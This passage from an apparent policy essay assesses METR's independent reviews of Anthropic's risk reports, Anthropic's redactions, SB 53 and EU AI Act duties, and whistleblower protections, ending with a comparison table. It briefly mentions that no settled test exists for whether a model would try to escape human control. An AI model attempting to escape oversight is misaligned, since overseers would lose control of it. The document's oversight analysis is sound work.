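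METR wrote this review from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. METR needed Anthropic's goodwill and still published an embarrassing judgement, which is good evidence that it was not simply protecting its access. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews. The harder test will come when METR thinks the risk is too high and Anthropic wants to continue. METR's reason for accepting the conclusion in October will also stop applying once models become capable enough.

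By then, Anthropic had offered better terms for future work. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they published but kept the right to require some redactions.

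That right soon mattered for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Someone who cared only about safety could accept that reason, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and describe how this affected its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the risk had been low and added that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

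Some critics think no agreement of this kind can work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its staff are socially too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accountants often face stricter rules about such ties. The reviews of May and October suggest that these ties have not silenced METR, but the reviews don't address the complaint that METR's access can be revoked.

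Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises another difficulty, which is that evaluators of AI risk have to rely heavily on judgement. An accountant checks a company's figures against established standards, but AI companies do not make standard claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to test whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop better methods. The redactions in November show that companies are far from doing this, since readers had to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they could not see.

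Comparing several companies could make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of risks from the AI agents they used internally. A company that refused to join the next round would stand out, but this pressure to take part would disappear if all four withdrew.

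### Legal duties in California and the European Union

A law can require a company to keep disclosing information when it would prefer to stop. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

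The duty to explain changes helps outsiders detect drift, because it puts a company's reason on record while they can still compare it with events. But the law does not require the reason to be good. The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode, that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for legal compliance, weaker than its main safety policy. Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. Calvin also complained about a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

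The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Regulators receive much of the information about risks and incidents in confidence, so the public depends on them to act on it.

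Employees may know about a problem before regulators do. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These protections do not cover a researcher who goes directly to the press.

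The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect a wider group, including contractors and former employees. In some circumstances they also protect people who speak publicly, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them and auditors 10 per cent. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. The sample omits frauds that nobody discovered, but the higher share in health care suggests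 that rewards, as well as protection, can encourage employees to report fraud. Neither California nor the EU offers AI employees a comparable reward, and an employee worried about a dangerous model may have no clear violation to report.

The table compares the safeguards by what they address and how well researchers have tested them.

| Safeguard | Drift it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main way it fails |
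|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with a standing opposition | Leaders who protect their own positions | Moderate for unions; very little for groups that serve outsiders | Voters no longer hold the founding aim |
| Renewal by a national body | Branches that only maintain themselves | Weak; one small comparison of union branches | The national body drifts |
| Active volunteer leaders | Dependence on paid staff | Good on effectiveness; none on loyalty to the aim | An energetic group pursues something else |
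| Rotation of office | Career politicians | Weak; one party that gave it up | Experience is lost and unelected staff gain influence |
| Planned ending | Survival as an end in itself | Weak; case studies without a comparison group | The date arrives before the work is done |
| Outside review | False reassurance and gradual loosening of standards | Strong for pollution audits; early and mixed for AI | The company withholds evidence or ends access |
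| Disclosure law | Unexplained changes to published limits | Too recent to judge | Companies promise less |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealed breaches | Moderate that staff expose fraud; little on AI | Staff fear retaliation or have no clear violation to report |
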